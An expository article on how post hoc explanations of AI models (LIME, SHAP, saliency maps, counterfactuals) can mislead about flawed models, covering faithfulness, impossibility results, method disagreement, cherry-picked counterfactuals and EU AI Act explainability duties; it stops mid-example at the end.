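# Post hoc explanations of flawed AI models: how they mislead and how regulators should treat them

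## What a post hoc explanation is and how it can mislead

A post hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output, generated after the output by a separate method or by the model itself. Developers use these explanations when a model is too complex for anyone to follow from input to result, or when its owner keeps its workings secret.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the applicant gets a letter citing high debt and a short credit history. The letter is easy to follow, and a loan officer might well have given the same reasons. But a second program produced them, by feeding the scoring model altered versions of the application and recording how the score changed. The applicant cannot tell from the letter whether debt and credit history really drove the score, whether a slightly different figure on the form would have reversed the decision, or whether the model marks down people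 from certain neighbourhoods.

### Why the law asks for explanations

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, puts strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes two ways a system can fall into this class. It may come under product safety law that already requires a third-party check, as software for reading medical scans can, or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act. Credit scoring is listed because a credit score determines a person's access to financial resources, according to the Act's recital 58 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, by the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

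The demand for explanations comes from a worry about unfair treatment that nobody can detect. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, points out, and so it can be hard to assess whether someone has suffered an unfair disadvantage. The European consumer organisation makes the same case from the customer's side in BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026): people who have no insight into a decision cannot challenge it. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86*, people whom a listed system seriously affects have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the party that uses the system. (The provider is the party that develops or markets it.)

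Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, accepts in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) that post hoc methods help researchers make discoveries and engineers improve models. But it questions whether they can be used securely and reliably to assess AI products and protect consumers.

### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Someone probably wrote the bank's letter by taking the two largest numbers from a table of attributions and putting them into words.

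For an image, the inputs are pixels, and the attribution usually takes the form of a picture, called a saliency map. An early version comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They took the model's score for one class, such as "dog", and calculated how fast that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a greyscale image, the brightness of the map at row $i$ and column $j$ is

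$$M_{ij}=\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $I_{ij}$ is the pixel. A bright spot therefore marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object itself, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. The boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although nobody had trained their model to locate anything.

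A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and is told that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but several different ones may help the applicant more than the smallest one, since some facts about a person are easier to change than others. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argue that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic, and a counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant.

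A written rationale gives the reasons for a model's decision in sentences. One way to produce rationales is to train a text generator on explanations that people have written, then have it write a similar one for each decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) notes that such training rewards text that people find convincing and does not guarantee that the text matches what the model did.

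### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is one of two feature attribution methods that recur throughout the research on credit scoring and other tabular data. It fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of one input.

The procedure starts by breaking the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. LIME switches random selections of these parts off, runs the complex model on each altered copy, and records the outputs. It then looks for a simple model, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms, that reproduces those outputs as well as possible. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is

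$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the complex model and $g$ is a candidate from $G$, the family of simple models. Each $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ lists which of its parts are on or off. The squared bracket measures how far apart the two models' outputs are on that copy. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity so that the chosen model is short enough to read.

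LIME describes the model's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues call such a description "locally faithful", and they warn that if the complex model is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words mattered. These models used at most ten words to classify any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the models tested hardly needed explaining.

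SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides an output among the inputs by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. $f_x(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the inputs in $S$, so the square bracket is the change in the expected prediction when input $i$ is added. This change depends on which inputs are already in $S$, and the formula averages it over every order in which the inputs could be added. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

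In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of default from debt and credit history alone, and its average prediction across all applicants is 10%. Given only one applicant's debt, the expected prediction is 18%. Given only that applicant's credit history, it is 14%, and given both it is 30%. If debt is added first, it contributes 8 points and credit history contributes 12. If credit history is added first, it contributes 4 points and debt contributes 16. Averaged over the two orders, debt contributes 12 points and credit history 8.

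The two shares add up to 20 points, the gap between 10% and 30%. SHAP shares always add up to the gap in this way, so each share is relative to a baseline, the reference input or population that provides the starting figure. Here the baseline is the whole pool of applicants, and a different pool would give different shares for the same person and model.

### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

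An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model relied on. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model's answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg object that researchers often confuse the two properties, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation.

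A reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it closely. Many accounts will fit any decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) compare this to the many curves that pass through a single point, and they doubt that the end user can tell an account of the real process from a rationalisation.

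Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions also doesn't show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the highlights that look better will make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

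Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they might delete the words an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's answer changes. Such tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

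An explanation simpler than the model cannot be perfectly faithful, because it must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or particular regions of the input. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues instead for models that people can read directly, because an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin's point matters to the refused applicant, who cannot find out whether the explanation in their own letter is one of the wrong ones. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is also only a claim until somebody tests it.

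An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by searching the neighbourhood of an input $x$ for the nearby input $x'$ that makes the following ratio largest, where $e$ stands for the explanation:

$$\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

A large value means that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the explanation. In one example, two photographs of a bull mastiff look the same, and the model gives that breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, yet their saliency maps are very different.

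When similar inputs receive different explanations, the fault may lie with the explanation method or with the model itself. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) objects that the usual measure of stability assumes the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes two neighbouring cases whose explanations differ because the classifier is erratic between them. Identical explanations would hide this erratic behaviour. But in a second paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that most methods at the time were unstable even when the underlying model was robust.

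Stability is also easy to fake. If a bank sent "high debt, short credit history" to every refused applicant, its explanations would be perfectly stable.

### Robust and unbiased models

Faithful, plausible and stable describe explanations. Robust and unbiased describe models. A model is robust if its decisions hold up under small input changes and in new settings. It is biased if it treats people worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, or if it produces unjustified gaps between groups. It can do so without ever receiving the trait, through a proxy: an input such as a postcode that carries information about it. A model may also rely on a shortcut, a signal that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A flawed model, in what follows, is one that is not robust, is biased or relies on a shortcut. (Some researchers also use "robust"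 for explanations that are stable.)

Because these words describe different things, a bad model can have a good explanation. Sovrano and colleagues note that if a model is discriminatory, an explanation that correctly shows the bias is still faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. For one husky that it misclassified as a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow, correctly showing the reason for the mistake.

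A post hoc explanation can also make a model appear to have a flaw it doesn't have. Rudin gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the available data, so a second model built to imitate the first could match its predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". That rule would be a false description of how the first model works. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, of depending on race. Even if such a model doesn't use race, age and criminal history could still act as proxies for it. But the same error could also affect a lender whose model is sound and uses only income and repayment record. If the imitation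 uses postcodes, and postcodes correlate with income, the explanation may wrongly attribute the lender's decisions to postcode.

### Three ways to be misled

An explanation of a flawed model can leave its reader with too good an opinion of the model in three different ways.

**The explanation is false.** It attributes the decision to something the model did not rely on, as when the bank's letter cites debt but the model relied on the postcode. Rudin's example shows how this can happen without dishonesty, since a second model can copy the first model's outputs almost perfectly while using different inputs. Close agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons are right.

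**An explanation can be true and still miss a defect that it has no way to express.** Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". LIME explains images by the presence or absence of patches, but sepia is a property of the whole picture, so no list of patches can express what the model is doing. Saliency maps have a similar gap, because they show where in the image the model found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with one map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute", and the two maps look essentially the same.

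The gap matters most for the loan. Even if debt and credit history really did drive the refusal, that is a fact about one decision. Whether the model is robust depends on what it would do with slightly different applications, and whether it is biased depends on how it treats other people. A faithful attribution for one applicant may not contain either fact. A counterfactual gives a little more information about robustness, because an applicant who is told that another £10 of income would have secured the loan learns something about how fragile the decision was. It still does not compare groups.

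**A reader may not recognise a defect that the explanation shows.** Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the wolf and husky predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted the classifier. The explanations helped, though a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change. But at least one student must have mentioned snow and trusted the classifier anyway, since 25 and 3 add up to more than 27.

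The defect was easier to spot in that case because it was crude, the readers had training, and anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. By contrast, a postcode in a list of reasons for refusing a loan looks harmless unless the reader knows who lives there.

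## What a feature attribution does and does not say about a model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that people cannot infer how a model's output would change if the facts changed from the attributions given by SHAP, or by any other method that shares two of its mathematical properties. People tend to make this inference anyway. A refused applicant who sees a large negative number beside "debt" will probably conclude that paying some of it off would raise the score. An engineer who sees 0 beside a watermark on an X-ray will conclude that the model ignores the watermark.

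Researchers draw such conclusions too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied entry criteria for cancer trials and took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

### Completeness and linearity

As in the earlier example of default risk, SHAP's shares always add up to the gap between the model's output for a person and its average output across the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues call any method with this property complete:

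$$\sum_{j}\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the person's data, $\Phi_j$ is the attribution of input $j$, $\mu$ is the baseline, and $X$ is a random case drawn from $\mu$.

Linearity concerns models that handle each input separately and then add up the results, so that $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$. For such a model, a linear method gives input $j$ the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model:

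$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j)$$

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks, under mild conditions on how smooth the model is. It starts from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the model's slope along the way:

$$\Phi_j=(x_j-\bar{x}_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

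Both properties sound desirable, and developers often choose these methods because of them. But together they leave only one possible attribution when the model is a sum of separate terms. By linearity, the attribution of input $j$ depends on $f_j$ alone. Since $f_j$ has a single input, completeness then assigns the whole gap to it:

$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This number compares the applicant with the baseline. It does not measure what happens when the applicant's own figure changes.

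### Two worked examples

Suppose a linear model takes $w$ points off a credit score for every £1,000 of debt. The attribution for debt is then $-w$ times the difference, in thousands of pounds, between the applicant's debt and the average debt in the baseline. If the average is £8,000, an applicant who owes £8,000 gets an attribution of 0 whether $w$ is 1 or 50. Yet if $w$ is 50, paying off £2,000 would add 100 points to the applicant's score.

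Now suppose that another score depends on the number of credit accounts, $x$, by the formula

$$s(x)=x(10-x)$$

The score rises until the applicant has five accounts and falls after that. The baseline is a person with one account, who scores 9. An applicant with seven accounts scores 21, so the attribution is +12. If the applicant takes this as encouragement and opens an eighth account, the score drops to 16.

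The attribution also depends on the choice of baseline. The applicant's attribution is 0 when the baseline is a person with three accounts, who also scores 21, and −3 when it is a person with four, who scores 24. All of these numbers are correct as comparisons, but none of them shows how an eighth account would change the applicant's score. The slope of the score at seven accounts, which is −4, does correctly indicate that the score would fall.

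SHAP can give an important input a score of 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which one input is enough to determine the model's prediction, yet SHAP assigns that input 0 and gives the remaining inputs nonzero scores. These are small models built to demonstrate the problem, but some of them are smooth, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

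Nonzero attributions can also be misread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical association with the outcome, but it helps the model correct another input. Suppose that a bank records each applicant's December income, which includes a one-off bonus, and that bonuses are unrelated to default. A good model subtracts the bonus to recover the applicant's normal pay. The bonus then gets an attribution, which is faithful because the model does use the bonus, but a loan officer may wrongly infer that people with bonuses are worse risks.

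### Why the reader can do no better than guess

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test of how the model behaves near $x$ when input $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ and everything else stays fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with $x_j$ in this range, and the alternative that it falls. For a question about a watermark, the null hypothesis would be that changing the watermark's pixels doesn't change the output.

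The reader sees only the attribution and applies some rule $h$, which turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. If $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ is the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true, and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ the set for which the alternative is true, the quality of the rule depends on two numbers:

$$\text{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}^{(0)}}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\bigr]$$

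$$\text{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}^{(1)}}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

Specificity is the chance of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over all the models in the set, so a rule has to work for every model. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. If a reader ignores the attribution and guesses, the two numbers add up to 1. For example, flipping a coin gives 0.5 on both, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

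The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat them:

$$\text{Spec}(h)\le 1-\text{Sens}(h)$$

It needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can take a range of values around $x_j$ and that the baseline includes some cases outside this small range. If the baseline is the training data, one example just outside the range is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include, for any behaviour near $x$, models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition because the most common type computes piecewise linear functions.

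The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the applicant without changing it nearby. The applicant has seven accounts and the baseline person has one. One model gives anyone with six to eight accounts $x(10-x)$ points, where $x$ is the number of accounts, so the applicant gets 21 points and the score is falling at seven. A second model gives people in that range $14+x$ points, so the applicant also gets 21 points, but the score is rising at seven. Neither formula applies outside that range, and both models give the baseline person 21 points. The applicant's attribution is therefore $21-21=0$ in both models.

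A reader who sees only the attribution of 0 has to treat the two models alike. If the reader rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(0)$, specificity is at most $1-h(0)$ and sensitivity is at most $h(0)$, so they sum to at most 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any pair of local behaviours and any attribution value.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from $x$, so asking only about tiny changes around $x$ does not help. The plain gradient does not depend on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a variant of SHAP that relies on the model's behaviour near the input.

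### Tests on trained models

Networks trained on real data might be better behaved than the worst case in a theorem. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. Average accuracy ranged from 80%, for credit approval and everyday objects, to 100% for wine. (For abalone, where the networks predicted a number, the mean squared error was 4.5.)

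For each network, they took 20 test cases and moved one input at a time, in 20 steps, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. This showed whether raising the input led to a higher average output than lowering it, which an applicant looking for a better score needs to know. It also showed whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparable trials. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs, and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

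In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. On some tabular datasets, simpler methods did much better: LIME, the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On other tabular datasets, they failed too. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set every input to its average than with one that set every input to its minimum, though both were often close to guessing.

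The image results are weaker evidence than the results for tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten individual pixels per image, whereas a radiologist would look at whole regions of a saliency map. The tabular tests are closer to how a lender would use an attribution, but the paper reports their results as plotted curves without summary scores. The curves support a general verdict on SHAP and Integrated Gradients better than a precise ranking of the methods.

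### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are defined as the lowest value over all models, so two awkward models are enough to prove the result. The result doesn't show that a particular lender's model is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation with a result about averages. For example, the models $f(x)=ax^2-x$ differ only in the number $a$, which is drawn from a standard bell curve. At $x=1$, the output rises with $x$ whenever $a$ is above 0.5. If the baseline's values average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, the attribution at $x=1$ is positive only when $a$ exceeds some threshold above 2. About 29% of the models have an $a$ between 0.5 and 2, where the attribution is negative even though the output rises.

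The theorem does not apply to some simple classes of model. If a reader knows that a model is linear and knows the baseline, they can find a feature's exact weight by dividing its attribution by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, unless the two are equal, as in the debt example. The proof also covers only the usual way of computing SHAP, which fills in missing inputs without regard to how they correlate with the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that takes correlations into account, but they did not prove it.

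The difficulty remains with other kinds of explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from all the models that a reader considers possible after seeing one prediction. An explanation rules some of them out, and the paper calls it informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other cases.

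By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The earlier result in favour of gradients is consistent with this because it holds only for changes that are small enough, and how small depends on the model. Adding a finite number of further explanations does not help.

The same explanations become informative once the reader has some guarantee about the model. Gradients are informative if the model's slope and curvature are low, counterfactuals if its output can change only at a limited rate, and SHAP if the model is a shallow tree. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest providing evidence of the model's robustness with the explanation. The bank's letter is more informative to the refused applicant if somebody has already shown that the scoring model meets the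 relevant condition.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the credit accounts example, a single run with $x=8$ answers the question.

Harder questions need more runs, and they can calculate how many. Suppose an auditor wants to know if any change to a group of $p$ inputs, each by at most $\delta$, can move the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. The auditor also knows that the output cannot change faster than some rate $L$. The test is to try $n$ random changes within the range and raise the alarm if any of them moves the output. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

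$$1-\left(1-\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}$$

With $L=1$, an input change of up to 5% and an output effect of 1%, five runs can detect the effect of a single input 92% of the time. For ten inputs together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a detection rate of about 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. For twenty inputs, the formula gives around 200 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no test can do much better in the worst case without more knowledge of the model.

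The method is therefore practical for a few inputs in a credit application but infeasible for all the pixels in a scan, unless the auditor narrows the question first. It also requires access to the model, which a bank or an auditor may have but the applicant with the letter does not.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. If the methods agreed, this might give some reassurance. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, give an example in which they don't. A neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and four methods explained the same prediction:

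| Method | Inputs that stand out |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Diabetes pedigree function (a score for family history), towards diabetes |
| SHAP | Glucose, towards diabetes; body mass index, away from it |
| LIME | Glucose and body mass index, towards diabetes; insulin, away from it |
| Integrated Gradients | Glucose and body mass index, towards diabetes; blood pressure, away from it |

Attribution methods can disagree about whether a patient's body mass index raised or lowered the predicted risk, and they may all be correct. If risk rises with body mass index and the patient's is slightly below average, a comparison with the average patient gives a negative number, while a comparison with a baseline of zero gives a positive one. A doctor would want to know which way body mass index counted, but a bar chart labeled "importance" does not show which comparison each bar uses.

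Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies about how often explanation methods conflict. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often met disagreements. Nearly all considered it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They counted explanations as disagreeing if the top inputs were different, were ranked in a different order, or had different signs. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

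Krishna and colleagues compared six feature attribution methods on four datasets. In one test, each method ranked the seven inputs of a neural network trained on criminal records from the COMPAS risk score. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The rankings sometimes conflicted more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which has 20 inputs.

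On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost unrelated (0.001). On the two tabular datasets, disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. This fits the theory that attributions are most reliable for simple models.

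In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants who saw a disagreement chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and Gradient times Input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations over faithful ones, so people may reject an explanation that exposes a flaw in the model because it looks wrong to them.

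Fourteen of the participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, and another 36% had no clear way to resolve them. The samples are small, and Krishna and colleagues chose the pairs because they conflicted, so the second study cannot show how often conflicts arise. Researchers have not done much better. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that introduced explanation methods, a third of which evaluated their explanations only by anecdote. They propose a numerical test called AXE.

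Even a single attribution method can give inconsistent answers, because the model itself may change. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found in *The Attribution Impossibility* that SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when a model was retrained on the same data with a different random seed. The cause is correlation between inputs. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, the model from one training run may rely mainly on the first and the model from the next run on the second, with nearly the same accuracy.

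Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can match each model, stay the same after retraining, and still put every input in order. They propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties, but that average no longer describes the individual model that made the decision.

Medical models show the same effect. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms. All the networks were accurate, but maps from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. The average was only slightly higher, 0.57, for recognising a normal heart rhythm, even though only a few parts of the trace should matter for that task.

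### Cherry-picking among valid counterfactuals

When explanations disagree, whoever issues them can choose which one to give. Even a single counterfactual method can produce many different explanations of one decision, all of them true. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate the risk with a lender, Bob, and an applicant, Alice. Bob tells Alice that she would have received the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He has also found that she would have received it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few facts as possible, and by that standard he should have given her the second explanation.

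In their definition, a set of models and methods generates the possible counterfactuals for a person. A utility function scores each one, for example by how few facts it changes, and the counterfactuals are ranked by score, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not at the top of the ranking. The definition leaves out motive, and it assumes that the provider chose a sensible utility function beforehand.

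That last condition is easy to get around. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, a woman of 30 has an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. One counterfactual changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male. Another changes her income to €26,000, her job to a permanent one and her age to 31. The first is preferred if the standard is the fewest changed features. If the lender instead puts all the features on a common scale and measures total distance, the second is closer to her, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both standards are common and defensible, so a lender who wants to keep gender out of sight can look at the counterfactuals first and then announce the standard that favours the one without a change of gender.

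How much an auditor can detect depends on what the provider shares. Hinns and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset for predicting income, using DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals at random. In the best case, the provider hands over the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated utility function. The provider in their test had secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data, the auditor could rerun the code for ten people and find closer counterfactuals than the ones disclosed.

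When the provider claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, checking the same ten people revealed nothing because too many candidates were tied. The auditor had to check 100 people to find 8 for whom a better candidate existed. At that rate, a random check of ten people would miss the practice more than 40% of the time. Even a perfect match shows only that the disclosed procedure could have produced the explanations, since the provider may have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

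An auditor with partial access might have the code but not the random seeds, or might not have the model. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, in which one run avoided the sensitive features and the other was free to use them. In 25 pairs, the restricted run did better despite having fewer options, changing fewer facts on average than the unrestricted run. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so chance strongly affects its results, and the effect of hiding a sensitive feature can be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

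An auditor who has only the explanations, such as a journalist or a group of applicants comparing their letters, can do very little. One better counterfactual would prove cherry-picking, but these auditors cannot query the model to find one, and ruling out cherry-picking would mean checking every possible candidate. Hinns and colleagues found an exception when the lender claims to use a simple model and the explanations are too complicated for it. A linear model cannot favour high earners among men and low earners among women, so letters with that pattern would show that the lender's account was false. Linear scorecards have long been standard in retail banking, but the lender is generally free to use something more complex.

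Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the choice in advance is better than looking for abuse afterwards. They want industries such as banking to agree on the utility function, the method and the reporting rules, and a policy to fix the random seeds before anyone sees the results.

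## Models whose decisions flip after small input changes

A model may be fragile even if nobody has cherry-picked its explanations. A small change to the input can flip the decision without changing the explanation, so people reading the explanation get no warning. It can also change only the explanation, so that two nearly identical patients get different reasons for the same result.

### When the decision flips and the explanation stays the same

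Suppose a model scores a scan by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a score above zero means "healthy". One patient's scan scores 0.2. Now move every input by 0.05 in the harmful direction: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Each move costs only 0.0005 points, but there are 1,000 of them:

$$0.2-1{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.05=-0.3$$

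The decision flips, but the gradient explanation stays the same, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, whatever the input. SHAP's shares each fall by 0.0005, so their order doesn't change either.

The shift in the score grows with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and the same weights, it would be only 0.01. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives high dimensionality as one reason why tiny changes can fool image models, which take in many thousands of pixels. The shift also depends on the direction of the changes. If each of the 1,000 inputs moved up or down at random, the moves would mostly cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.016. A developer who tested this model with random noise would almost certainly conclude that it was robust.

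The explanation in this example is perfectly faithful. An engineer with all 1,000 weights and the score could use it to find the weakness by adding up the sizes of the weights (10), multiplying by 0.05 and comparing the result with 0.2. A doctor looking at a saliency map, or an applicant reading the top two reasons in a letter, can't do this. The engineer couldn't rely on this calculation for a non-linear model either, because the slope may change as the inputs change.

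### When the decision holds and the explanation changes

For the opposite problem, take a model with two inputs that approves an application when the following score is positive:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+50x_2^2$$

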